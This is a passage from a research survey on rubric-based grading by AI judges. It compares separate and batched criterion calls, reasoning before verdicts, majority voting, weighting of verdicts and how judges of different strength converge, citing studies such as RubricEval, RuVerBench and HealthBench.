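| 3 | −25.6 | −27.8 | −19.3 | −11.5 |
| 4 | −31.3 | −26.0 | −23.0 | −15.7 |
| 5 | −19.7 | −31.6 | −35.4 | −25.8 |

These figures are noisy because the subset has few unmet coding criteria. One of the other judges gained 6.6 points with three criteria per call. But noise in one small category can't produce losses of 20 to 35 points. The overall score averages sensitivity and specificity over four categories, so a judge that got every unmet planning criterion wrong would lose at most 12.5 points.

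Some of the loss may come from malformed replies rather than poor judgment. When a reply remained unreadable after automatic correction, Peng and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones. A malformed reply therefore randomizes one verdict in separate grading but can randomize five in a batched call.

The newest evidence is much less favourable to separate calls. Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grade nine datasets in both separate and batched calls. They compared each judge on each dataset with the decision model Jev, whose verdicts were the same in both conditions. In separate calls, the judges were significantly more accurate than Jev in four of the 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in four. In batched calls, the counts were three and four, so batching barely changed how the judges compared with Jev. The rubrics averaged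 4.9 criteria, about the same as the instructions behind RubricEval, so shorter lists don't explain why batching did so little harm.

The judges may explain it, because all three are newer than GPT-4.1 and reason before they answer. The material was also easier to batch, since Rao and Callison-Burch didn't choose criteria because they were disputed, and no text in the seven datasets with graded scales was longer than about 1,100 words. The comparison with Jev is indirect and some of the datasets are small, so a difference of several points could have gone unnoticed. Still, a designer with a recent judge and short answers has little reason to expect the 8 to 12 points that Pan and colleagues found. Separate calls still look much safer for long agent trajectories.

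### How one verdict can affect another

A language model generates each token based on everything before it, so in a batched call the verdict on the fourth criterion depends on the first three verdicts as well as on the answer. In the wet phone example, a judge that has just marked "switch the phone off" as met might be more likely to accept "don't plug anything in" as a warning about charging.

Huynh and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias, in which an early impression of the answer carries over to later criteria. Human graders have a similar problem, which psychologists call the halo effect. Rao and Callison-Burch trace the halo effect to work by Thorndike in 1920, and they chose separate calls as their main method partly to avoid it.

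The essay results offer some support for the idea that an impression carries over from earlier marks to later ones. On two of the three essay tasks, GPT-4o marked content, prompt adherence, language and narrativity in that order. Batching raised its agreement with the experts on content (by 0.02 and 0.04), which has no earlier marks to distort it, and lowered it on language, the third trait (by 0.03 and 0.01). But agreement recovered slightly on narrativity, the fourth trait, and language was the hardest to mark even in separate calls. Shuffling the order of the traits would show how much of the pattern comes from position.

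The gain on content also suggests that seeing the whole rubric can help a judge. When the rubric includes a separate mark for language, the judge may be less likely to lower the content mark for clumsy sentences.

Huynh and colleagues also found that in batched calls on InFoBench, both judges gave "yes" a very high probability on most questions, while in separate calls their answers were distributed more like the experts'. Leniency alone can't explain why tau fell to about a third of its value. Tau depends only on the order of the probabilities, so raising all of them by a similar amount would leave it nearly unchanged. The judges must also have become worse at telling met criteria from unmet ones.

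Pan and colleagues propose a simpler mechanism, interference, in which a judge that checks several requirements at once is more likely to overlook one. Peng and colleagues give a similar explanation for coding trajectories. In a batched call, the judge has to search the same 49,400 tokens for evidence on several criteria at once. That would explain why batching did so much harm on trajectories and so little on reports, which are about a seventh as long. These mechanisms are compatible, and none of the comparisons was designed to distinguish them.

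### What separate calls cost

If each criterion is graded in a separate call, longer rubrics require more calls. The benchmarks RubricEval draws on contain 20,685 criteria for 4,273 instructions, so grading one model's answers to all of them takes 20,685 separate calls, or 4,273 if each call covers all the criteria for one instruction.

Grading each criterion separately raises the cost by less than it raises the number of requests. Rao and Callison-Burch needed 5,003 separate requests or 1,021 batched ones for the same verdicts, almost a fivefold difference. Separate grading cost about 1.8 times as much with GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 1.2 times as much with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. For Gemini, that was roughly $20 instead of $11. The cost difference is smaller because a batched request is longer, since it contains every criterion, and the judge still has to write a verdict and an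 explanation for each one. Batching reduced output mainly by cutting reasoning, which fell by about half for Luna and a third for the other two. Part of the saving therefore comes from the judge reasoning less about each criterion.

These texts were short. When an answer is long, it makes up most of the input, and separate grading sends it again for every criterion. Grading four criteria on an average RuVerBench trajectory takes about 200,000 input tokens in separate calls and 50,000 in one batched call. Some providers discount repeated input, which reduces the difference in cost, but separate calls are still most expensive on long trajectories, where they seem to matter most.

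A designer can also have several judges grade the criteria in a batch first, then make separate calls only for the criteria they disagree on, as Pan and colleagues did when they built RubricEval. This avoids more calls when the judges agree more often, but it misses any criterion on which they all make the same mistake.

### When one overall mark does better

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, written for the research organization RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five grading methods. In the simplest, the judge received the whole rubric and gave one overall mark. In criteria decomposition, a model split the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria. In "list of items", the judge assessed each item of an existing list in a separate call, and the yes/no verdicts were added up. In the fourth method, a model rewrote the rubric in more detail, and in the fifth, software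 tuned the prompt automatically.

They tested these methods on four benchmarks with marks from human graders:

- PERSUADE: 235 school essays, marked from 1 to 6.
- HarmBench: 596 replies to harmful requests. Three people each decided whether the model had complied, and the mark is the number who said yes.
- BioTAQ: 48 answers to biology questions, each with its own list of 1 to 22 items.
- TwistDNA: attempts by AI agents to order a DNA sequence, marked from 0 to 6.

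The table compares the overall mark with the finer method that Dev and colleagues used on each benchmark. Each figure is the average distance from the human mark, as a share of the scale, so lower is better.

| Judge | PERSUADE: overall → decomposed | HarmBench: overall → decomposed | BioTAQ: overall → list of items | TwistDNA: overall → list of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 → 0.136 | 0.098 → 0.235 | 0.120 → 0.144 | 0.038 → 0.086 |
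| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 → 0.142 | 0.114 → 0.218 | 0.152 → 0.136 | 0.041 → 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 → 0.155 | 0.105 → 0.196 | 0.131 → 0.146 | 0.045 → 0.076 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 → 0.167 | 0.146 → 0.251 | 0.175 → 0.148 | 0.105 → 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 → 0.180 | 0.133 → 0.387 | 0.263 → 0.155 | 0.060 → 0.081 |

Decomposition was worse in all ten comparisons, and on HarmBench it at least roughly doubled the error. Dev and colleagues conclude that it consistently underperforms and recommend one overall rubric as the default. The evidence is good for the kind of decomposition they tested, but they tried it on only two of the four benchmarks, and GPT-4.1 did almost equally well on essays with either method.

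The decomposed rubrics may also have been poor. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the criteria, and an algorithm set their weights using 85 synthetic examples. With decomposed rubrics, GPT-4.1 mini's error was 0.090 on the synthetic essays and 0.142 on real ones. The errors of GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku also rose by more than half. Real essays may be harder to mark, or the weights may fit the synthetic ones too closely. In RubricEval, by contrast, people wrote or checked every criterion. Dev and colleagues also left out reasoning models, so their results may not apply to current judges.

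The list of items did better than decomposition, at least on BioTAQ, where it helped the three cheaper judges and slightly hurt GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Most of these differences are well within the margin of error. The exception is Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error fell from 0.263 to 0.155. Its 95% intervals barely overlap, and a paired test might have found the difference significant, since both methods graded the same 48 answers. This would fit the idea that weaker judges have more trouble with several criteria at once, though Kimi K2.6's losses on coding trajectories show that strong judges can have it too.

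Huynh and colleagues also found that an overall mark did better. On InFoBench, GPT-4o's overall marks had a tau of 0.536 with the experts' overall marks, compared with 0.464 for separate yes/no questions. These two figures are not on the same scale, however. The version of tau that they used adjusts for ties:

τ = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

C is the number of pairs that the judge and the experts put in the same order, D is the number they put in opposite orders, and N is the number of all pairs. T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in the experts' scores and in the judge's scores. The experts' yes/no answers produce many ties, while the judge's probabilities produce hardly any. If the experts say "yes" to a share p of the questions, even a judge that ranks every "yes" above every "no" can only reach a tau of √(2p(1 − p)), which is 0.71 if half the answers are "yes" and 0.57 if 80%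 are. A tau of 0.464 is therefore closer to the maximum than it would be if the judge could reach 1.

A fairer comparison gives both methods the same target. When Huynh and colleagues compared the share of "yes" verdicts with the experts' overall marks, GPT-4o reached 0.474 in separate calls and 0.34 in batched ones. The overall mark still did better, at 0.536, but by a smaller margin. The two judges also agreed with each other a little more on overall marks (0.75) than on separate questions (0.67).

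### What the reference label measures

Decomposition falls behind here because the experts' overall marks only partly agree with their own answers to the individual questions. On InFoBench, the tau between their overall marks and their shares of "yes" was only about 0.54. So a judge that answered every question exactly as the experts did would match their overall marks about as well as GPT-4o did by giving an overall mark directly. Ties may account for part of this limit, and the rest comes from the difference between an overall impression and a count of "yes" answers.

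The studies that favour finer grading, by Pan and colleagues and by Peng and colleagues, check each verdict against a reference label for that criterion and never combine the verdicts. Dev and colleagues combine the verdicts and check whether the result reproduces a human mark for each answer. A method can therefore be accurate on individual criteria and still do badly at reproducing the human marks.

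The type of criterion also matters. A judge can check whether a list runs from oldest to newest without considering anything else. But strong critical thinking in an essay depends on how its parts work together, and a list of subcriteria may leave out some of what the expert noticed or add things the expert ignored. For one of the essay tasks that Huynh and colleagues used, the graders who gave overall marks were told to ignore spelling and grammar, but the list of traits included writing conventions. GPT-4o's overall marks had a tau of 0.437 with those graders' marks, compared with 0.279 for its combined trait marks. On the other two tasks, tau was higher for the overall marks by 0.03 and 0.04.

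HarmBench probably shows the same mismatch in a more extreme form. Its rubric is mostly a set of conditions, and failing any one of them disqualifies a reply. For example, a reply doesn't count if it is harmful but does something other than what the user requested, or if the user requested code and it contains none. A weighted sum gives such a reply partial credit for the conditions it meets, while a human grader would give it zero.

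The experts on BioTAQ awarded one point per item, so adding up yes/no verdicts copies their method. That may be why the list of items was competitive there. Its error also fell as the lists got longer, perhaps because more of the wrong verdicts cancelled out in the total.

### Adding up the verdicts

A list can rank two answers wrongly even when every verdict is right. In an invented example, a building manager asks for a short notice telling residents that the water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 12. Notice X is well written but gives the day as Thursday. Notice Y has the right day but is too long and has no greeting.

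| Criterion | Notice X | Notice Y |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct day and hours | unmet | met |
| Opens with a greeting | met | unmet |
| Stays under 40 words | met | unmet |
| Says whom to call with questions | met | met |
| Ends with the manager's name | met | met |
| Share of criteria met | 0.80 | 0.60 |

An expert would choose notice Y, because X would leave residents without water on a day they hadn't prepared for, but the count puts X ahead. A better judge, separate calls or more reasoning would not change the count, since all ten verdicts are already correct. Huynh and colleagues make the same point about InFoBench, which scores responses by their share of "yes" answers and so gives every question equal weight.

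Weights can correct the ranking. If the day and hours are worth w points and the other criteria one point each, X scores 4 / (w + 4) and Y scores (w + 2) / (w + 4), so Y scores higher when w is greater than 2. But a notice with the right day and nothing else outscores X only if w is greater than 4. To keep any answer from making up for a wrong day, the essential criterion has to outweigh all the others combined, or the benchmark has to give zero to any answer that fails it.

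Another option is to rank one answer above another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Huynh and colleagues used this rule, known as Pareto dominance, for the essays because they had no basis for choosing weights. It would leave X and Y unranked. One disputed verdict can also remove a ranking that the other verdicts support.

Heavy weights also make a score more sensitive to disagreement between judges. With w = 5, notice X scores 0.44 and notice Y 0.78, which matches the expert's preference. But if two judges disagree only about whether a notice gives the correct day and hours, their scores for it differ by 0.56, compared with 0.20 when all criteria have equal weight.

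## Reasoning and repeated votes before the verdict

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, so a judge that has to start with "met" or "unmet" decides before it has written any reasoning, even when it has only one criterion to check. An explanation written afterward can't change the verdict. If the judge writes its rationale first, it can base the verdict on it. For example, it can count the words in a notice before deciding whether the notice stays under 40. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes writing the rationale first, with a separate call for each criterion, as a common way to use AI judges on open-ended tasks.

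Developers train reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 to work through a problem at length before replying, so they do this even if the prompt doesn't ask for reasons. Users can often set how much such a model thinks, or switch its thinking off. A written rationale and built-in thinking can both correct slips, such as a miscount or an overlooked passage. They are less likely to help a judge that misunderstands the criterion, since it may reason from that misunderstanding to the wrong verdict.

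In repeated voting, the same judge grades a criterion several times, and its most common verdict becomes the final one. This reduces random error, because mistakes that vary from run to run tend to cancel out, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

### Gains from written reasons

In the comparison by Pan and colleagues, writing reasons before the verdict raised both judges' balanced accuracy by 6.7 to 9.0 points, in separate and batched calls. The table lists these gains by type of instruction. Constrained instructions set many requirements at once, and compositional instructions link their requirements through conditions or a fixed sequence.

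| Instructions | Qwen2.5-32B, separate | GPT-4.1, separate | Qwen2.5-32B, batched | GPT-4.1, batched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | +11.6 | +12.9 | +12.7 | +8.8 |
| Compositional | +7.6 | +2.5 | +4.7 | +6.4 |
| Multi-turn | +8.7 | +8.9 | +7.5 | +1.8 |
| System | +5.8 | +2.6 | +11.0 | +11.2 |
| Overall | +8.4 | +6.7 | +9.0 | +7.0 |

Reasons and separate calls seem to correct mostly different errors, because their combined gain is nearly the sum of their individual gains. Together they raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 18.8 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16.4, compared with sums of 19.1 and 17.0. Reasons also narrowed GPT-4.1's lead over Qwen2.5-32B, from 6.5 to 4.8 points in separate calls and from 2.5 to 0.5 in batched ones.

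The labels may favour reasoning, because GPT-4.1 helped to produce RubricEval's Easy labels by the same procedure it follows when it gives reasons in a separate call. But Qwen2.5-32B had no part in the labelling and gained more from reasoning than GPT-4.1 did, so the labelling procedure can't explain the whole effect.

RuVerBench suggests the same effect. Of its 18 judges, Llama 3.1 8B was the only one that ran without built-in thinking, and the only one that scored higher on coding trajectories (61.7) than on research reports (51.6). The prompt for reports required the reply to begin with "yes" or "no", while the prompt for trajectories put the reasoning before the result. This order mattered less for the other judges because they had already reasoned before replying. However, the evidence is weak because it comes from one small model on two different kinds of material.

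Giving reasons can also make a judge more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested, among other things, whether the answer that a judge scores higher also wins when the judge compares the two answers directly. Most consistency measures got worse when the prompt forbade a rationale. These measures track whether a judge's decisions agree with each other, not how often they are right.

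### Where reasoning made no difference

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares judges' scores for planned tool calls with those of a scoring program. It found almost no benefit from reasoning in tests of one judge, the reasoning model QwQ-32B, with thinking switched on and off. In 24 comparisons, thinking never changed agreement with the program by more than 0.3 points, and in several it lowered agreement slightly.

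Verma and colleagues call this a test of chain-of-thought reasoning, but it tests built-in thinking, not a rationale requested in the prompt. Whether thinking was on or off, the reply format put each score before a one-sentence justification. They don't report whether QwQ-32B, which its developers trained to reason before every answer, wrote noticeably less with thinking off.

The prompt may have hidden any benefit of thinking in the half of the comparisons that had no reference plan. The judge had instructions to give full marks unless it saw a clear violation, and a judge that gives nearly every plan full marks has little opportunity to show what thinking adds. If a script gave every plan full marks, its agreement with the program would equal the program's average score, which was 84.5% for the hardest plans by Llama 3.3 70B. Without a reference plan, QwQ-32B reached 84.4% agreement on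 these plans, both with thinking on and with thinking off. In all 12 comparisons without a reference plan, its agreement was between 0.5 points below and 4.2 points above that of such a script.

When QwQ-32B was given a reference plan, it clearly distinguished good plans from bad ones. On the hardest plans by SmolLM3 3B, a small open model, it scored 77.2%, while the script would have scored 65.5%. Thinking still added only 0.3 points. This fits Lin's exam study, in which raising a judge's reasoning effort changed its average score by at most 0.006 of full marks when the rubric contained the official answer.

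*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports the least favourable result for written explanations. It compares six prompts on HealthBench criteria, measuring agreement between the majority verdict of five judges and physicians by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "unmet". The official HealthBench prompt, which asks for an explanation, scored lowest, at 0.619. A prompt that presented the same criteria but asked only for a verdict scored 0.681. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 0.035 to 0.088), but the two prompts also differ in wording and output format, and either could have caused it.

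### What could reconcile these results

Differences in built-in thinking between judges might explain part of the conflict. Neither GPT-4.1 nor Qwen2.5-32B is a reasoning model, so they could work through a criterion before deciding only by writing a rationale. A judge that already thinks by default would gain less from being asked for one. This is conjecture, because none of these studies tested the effect of requesting a rationale from the same judge with thinking on and off.

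It also doesn't explain the HealthBench result. Han and Kim ran their judges at low or minimal reasoning settings, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did no thinking before they replied. These judges should have benefited most from an explanation, yet their agreement with physicians fell.

The presence of a reference answer is a better-supported explanation, since reasoning effort began to matter when Lin removed it. RubricEval's judges had no reference answer, and they gained from reasoning. QwQ-32B had a reference plan in half of its comparisons and gained almost nothing in those comparisons. However, Lin had no human grades to show whether the extra effort also made the judges more accurate.

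More reasoning may also stop improving accuracy at some point. The judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested reasoned much less in batched calls and apparently lost little accuracy. On RuVerBench, GPT-5.4 at its highest thinking setting still fell 10.6 points short of perfect balanced accuracy on coding trajectories.

### A correct explanation with the wrong verdict

Before their main experiment, Han and Kim tried each judge on a few invented cases, including one for HealthBench criterion C31. An answer fails C31 if it asks the user for more information. In this case, the user says that a clinic directory lists Desk Azure as the place to collect a printed visit summary, and asks where to collect it. The bad answer asks which desk the directory lists and which document the user is collecting.

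Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that this answer contains follow-up questions and should therefore fail, but its verdict was "true", meaning that the criterion was met. Its explanation ends with "the criteria is met (meaning it fails the rubric requirement)". The judge found the right evidence and applied the right rule, but confused failing the criterion with meeting it. This mistake is easy to make with negated criteria, because "true" means that something is absent. GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning switched off, gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation, so the cause of its error is unknown.

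Han and Kim describe Haiku's explanation as coming before the verdict, but in the reply they print, the verdict comes first. Software may have rearranged the fields afterwards. If Haiku did write the verdict first, the explanation could not have influenced it, and the odd last sentence looks like an attempt to justify a decision already made. If the other judges used the same order, the official prompt's low score would be weak evidence about the effect of reasoning before the verdict. The order in the raw output is worth checking when a rationale is meant to improve the verdict, because a prompt that asks for reasons first doesn't guarantee that the judge will write them first.

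Such contradictions are probably rare, because a judge that reaches a wrong verdict usually gives reasons that support it. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, human annotators read the rationales behind wrong verdicts and tried to infer the verdict from each one. They inferred the judge's wrong verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct one from 2%. For most of the remaining 11%, they could not tell.

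This limits what an automatic consistency check can achieve. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) has GPT-4o compare each verdict with its rationale, without judging the code, and flag mismatches such as a "yes" with a negative rationale. Such a check could catch the C31 error but, by *PRIMEAPE*'s figures, would miss nearly all other wrong verdicts. It could also raise false alarms, because *PRIMEAPE*'s automatic method read the correct verdict into 14% of the same rationales, seven times as many as the human readers did.

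### What voting can correct

Suppose a judge has probability p of giving the right verdict on a criterion, and its votes are independent. With an odd number of votes n, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n votes. The table applies this to a judge that is right 70% of the time on one criterion and 30% of the time on another.

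| Votes | Right 70% of the time | Right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 16.3% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 9.9% |

Five votes raise accuracy on the easier criterion by almost 14 points and lower it on the harder one by the same amount. If a benchmark had equal numbers of each, voting would make the judge more consistent but no more accurate. Voting helps only because a competent judge is right more often than wrong on most criteria.

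Peng and colleagues tested voting with six judges on a fifth of RuVerBench. Voting improved accuracy on both coding trajectories and research reports, with a larger gain on the trajectories, and most of the gain came within three to five votes. They measured the gain against a single vote at a temperature of 1, a setting that controls how random a model's replies are. For a judge that normally runs at a lower temperature, part of the gain may only undo the randomness added by the higher temperature.

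Peng and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to errors that a judge makes consistently, which no number of votes can correct. The formula implies that when a judge is usually wrong on a criterion, further votes make a correct verdict even less likely.

How often a judge's verdict changes between runs limits how much voting can help. A single verdict differs from the judge's usual one at most as often as two runs differ from each other. On HealthBench, Han and Kim found that two runs of the same judge differed on 8.6% of verdicts for GPT-6 Luna, on 2% to 3% for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and on none for Claude Haiku 4.5. Voting could therefore change at most about one in twelve of Luna's verdicts, and Haiku would probably repeat its C31 error however often it voted. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports similar stability, with 98.3%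 agreement between repeated verdicts from a judge that graded ten solutions ten times each.

More reasoning effort can reduce the same random error. When Lin had GPT-5.6 Luna grade the same answers repeatedly, the standard deviation of its scores was 0.080 of full marks at low effort and 0.038 at high effort. Averaging n independent scores divides the standard deviation by √n, so one high-effort grading was about as steady as the average of four or five low-effort ones.

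Votes can also come from different judges, which are less likely to make the same errors. On disputed criteria with human labels, Pan and colleagues found that a majority vote of four judges was right 69.5% of the time. Their labelling procedure, which requires o3 and DeepSeek-R1 to agree after reading the judges' explanations, was right 85.4% of the time. Part of the improvement comes from discarding the criteria on which the two models disagree.

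## How far judges of different ability converge

Separate calls, reasoning and voting can improve a judge, but they don't necessarily bring a weak judge closer to a strong one. Two judges can converge in the benchmark scores they produce, in their verdicts on individual criteria, or in their accuracy against reference labels.

Suppose an answer meets only the first two of four criteria. Judge A marks the first and third as met, and judge B marks the second and fourth. Each judge gives the correct score of 50% and gets two of the four verdicts right, but they disagree on every criterion.

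If a is the share of criteria that only judge A marks as met, and b the share that only judge B marks as met, then

difference in score = a − b

share of verdicts that differ = a + b

Two judges' scores can differ by at most the share of verdicts on which they disagree. The same limit applies to their accuracy, because exactly one of them is right on each disputed criterion. Judges who agree on 95% of verdicts can therefore be at most 5 points apart in score or accuracy. But two judges with equal scores and equal accuracy can still disagree often.

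### Three judges grade the same answers

The most direct evidence on scores comes from an experiment by Pan and colleagues. GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 all graded the same answers from Qwen2.5-7B to CFBench, a benchmark of Chinese instructions that each contain several constraints.

| Grading method | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batched, without reasoning | 55% (GPT-5.1) | 80% (GPT-4o) | 25 points |
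| Separate, with reasoning | 62% | 74% | 12 points |

Separate calls and reasoning together cut the gap by about half, to 12 points. That is still a large difference for a benchmark. In ComplexIF, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 were only 1.8 points apart under the same judges.

In batched grading, GPT-4o gave the highest score and GPT-5.1 the lowest. GPT-4o is the least accurate of the three judges on RubricEval's Hard set (56%), and GPT-5.1 is the most accurate (72%). The weaker judge may have scored higher because it overlooked failures or because it was more lenient. Pan and colleagues had no reference labels for these answers, so it is unclear which score was closest to the truth.

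They attribute the remaining gap to differences in capability. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because differences in leniency would also leave a gap. The experiment also covers only three judges and one graded model, and it compares scores rather than individual verdicts.

### Two explanations for the narrower gap

The formula for the share of criteria marked met shows how such a change could happen. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody measured the judges' sensitivity and specificity on CFBench. In this example, Qwen2.5-7B is assumed to truly meet 65% of the criteria.

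| Situation | Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | A | 96% | 50% | 73% | 80% |
| Before | B | 79% | 90% | 84.5% | 55% |
| After, both more accurate | A | 94% | 63% | 78.5% | 74% |
| After, both more accurate | B | 87% | 85% | 86% | 62% |
| After, accuracy unchanged | A | 90% | 56% | 73% | 74% |
| After, accuracy unchanged | B | 86% | 83% | 84.5% | 62% |

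In the middle two rows, both judges become more accurate, and the difference between them shrinks from 11.5 to 7.5 points of balanced accuracy. In the last two rows, judge A becomes stricter and judge B more lenient, but neither gets better at telling met from unmet criteria. The reported scores are the same in both cases, so the CFBench scores alone can't show which explanation is right, though RubricEval's other results make some gain in accuracy likely.

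The gap also depends on which model is graded. With the "before" values, the two judges would be 33 points apart on a model that truly meets 30% of its criteria and 18 points apart on one that meets 95%. With the more accurate judges, the gaps would be 17.5 and 8 points. The same three judges could therefore have produced a noticeably different result on another model's answers.

### Verdicts that cancel out in the score

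Two judges that each have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity agree on every model's score but can still disagree on individual criteria. If their errors are independent, judge A is right and judge B wrong on 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of criteria, and the reverse is true on another 9%, so they disagree on 18% of criteria.

By the same calculation, the illustrative judges above would disagree on 33% of criteria before the change if their errors were independent. Afterwards they would disagree on 26% if both had become more accurate, and on 30% if their accuracy had stayed the same. Disagreement can therefore fall by much less than half even when the score gap halves.

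Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of AI research systems shows the same effect in real verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed in 78.5% of the 2,793 pairs of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.532.

In 452 (75%) of the 600 disagreements, Gemini 3 Flash marked the criterion as met and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. The other 148 went the opposite way. The net difference is 304 verdicts, or 10.9% of all pairs, which is close to the average difference of 10.3 points in the weighted scores. So only about half of the 21.5% disagreement on verdicts appeared in the scores.

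| Graded system | Verdicts that differ | Kappa | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 22.8% | 0.497 | 15.1 points |
| Gemini DeepResearch | 24.6% | 0.398 | 11.8 points |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 17.1% | 0.654 | 3.9 points |

The two judges' scores for Grok3 DeepSearch are nearly the same, although about one in six of their verdicts differs. Their verdicts differ most often for Gemini DeepResearch, but the gap between their scores is smaller there than for OpenAI DeepResearch.

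Disagreements between judges are less likely to cancel out when there are few criteria. The judges ranked the three systems in the same order overall, but they agreed on the full order for only 15 of the 65 individual questions, which had about 14 criteria each. Random rankings would agree on about 11, since there are six possible orders. The judges agreed on the best system for 57% of questions, compared with 33% by chance.

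This matters to anyone who uses the individual verdicts, for example to find out which requirements a model fails. A small difference between two judges' overall scores is weak evidence that the judges agree on those verdicts.

### Accuracy can improve without converging

A better grading method can make two judges more accurate without narrowing the gap between them. When Pan and colleagues combined separate calls with reasoning, both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-32B improved, but GPT-4.1's lead grew from 2.5 to 4.8 points. The table shows each judge's balanced accuracy on the Easy and Hard criteria separately.

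| Criteria | Grading method | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Batched, without reasoning | 65.98% | 69.05% | 3.1 points |
| Easy | Separate, with reasoning | 87.99% | 95.72% | 7.7 points |
| Hard | Batched, without reasoning | 48.96% | 50.50% | 1.5 points |
| Hard | Separate, with reasoning | 62.80% | 63.23% | 0.4 points |

The gap grew on the Easy criteria and shrank on the Hard ones, and the labels probably explain some of this. GPT-4.1 helped set the Easy labels by grading in the same way, so its 95.72% score partly measures how consistently it repeated its earlier verdicts. The selection of Hard criteria worked against it. That the overall gap grew is therefore only weak evidence that better grading favours the stronger judge.

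In batched grading on the Hard set, both judges were practically guessing, which hid the stronger one's advantage. The small gap between them there is therefore also no sign of equal ability.

A wider range of judges gives clearer evidence. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested four sizes of Qwen3 with one criterion per call. Their benchmark PointRubric has six criteria for each question, and GPT-4o supplied the reference labels. They obtained each judge's verdict in three ways:

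- The judge wrote a verdict.
- Software compared the probabilities that the judge gave to "yes" and "no".
- A simple classifier, trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, read the verdict from the judge's internal activity.

The table gives the weighted share of verdicts that matched GPT-4o's.

| Judge | Written verdict | Probabilities | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 37.0% | 58.2% | 80.2% |
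| Qwen3 1.7B | 51.8% | 76.6% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 79.0% | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 88.8% | 90.7% | 91.4% |

With written verdicts, the smallest and largest judges were 52 points apart even though each call contained only one criterion, so separate grading doesn't make such different judges equal. Some of the gap probably comes from replies that the software couldn't read, which Xie and colleagues treated as invalid. That would explain why the smallest judge did worse than a coin toss and why it gained 21 points when it no longer had to write anything.

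But format was only part of the problem. On a second set, with science questions, the smallest judge scored a macro F1 of 0.413 with written verdicts and 0.433 with probabilities, while the largest scored 0.609 and 0.756.

The trained classifier reduced the gap on PointRubric to 11 points. Even the smallest model apparently computes much of the information needed for a verdict without expressing it in its output. But the classifier was trained on GPT-4o's labels, so the judges converged on GPT-4o's verdicts, including any mistakes. A human check of 600 of these labels found 90.9% weighted agreement, with most disagreements on softer criteria such as clarity and completeness.

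Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar lack of convergence on 80 chatbot conversations with six criteria each, most of them graded on a scale. Gemini 3 Flash matched 57.3% of the reference labels, GPT-5.4 nano 48.3% and Llama 3.1 8B 19.2%. With a few worked examples in the prompt and the answer options in random order, the figures were 60.4%, 51.0% and 19.4%. The weakest judge gained least, so the gap between the strongest and weakest grew slightly. They ran each condition only once, and a language model wrote the labels. The 3-point changes may therefore be noise, but the 40-point gap between judges is not.

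Strong judges can already be close in accuracy. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with human graders on reports by three AI research systems. With met/unmet verdicts, the judges' macro F1 ranged from 0.717 to 0.760, and they were never more than 3 points apart on the same system's reports. Adding a middle option for partly met criteria lowered all the scores to between 0.527 and 0.567, but the judges stayed about as close together. Some of that drop is inevitable because a judge is less likely to pick the right label by chance from three options than from two. These figures don't measure how often the three judges reached the same verdict.

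### Do rubrics help small judges most?

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim for convergence in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They report that a rubric improves judges of every size but helps small judges most, which narrows the gap between small and large judges. They used rubrics to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a judge scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

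The claim rests mainly on a test with about 3,000 pairs of answers to HealthBench prompts. In each pair, a clinician had approved one answer, and the other was a copy that o3 had deliberately made worse, for instance by removing a safety warning or adding outdated information. A judge rated both answers from 1 to 10, either with a rubric or without one. The judge was right if it gave the approved answer the higher rating.

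Seeing a rubric helped the smaller judges most in this test. The judges gave one overall rating instead of deciding each criterion, so the test doesn't show whether grading the criteria one by one would have the same effect. The best rubrics also came from a model that had seen a reference answer, probably the approved answer in the pair. Such a rubric would list much of what the worse copy lacks. In Lin's exam study, too, judges of different ability gave similar scores when the rubric contained the official answer.

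Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer still did better than no rubric, so the reference answer can't explain the whole benefit. Judges may also converge partly because a large judge that already picks the right answer in most pairs has little room to improve.

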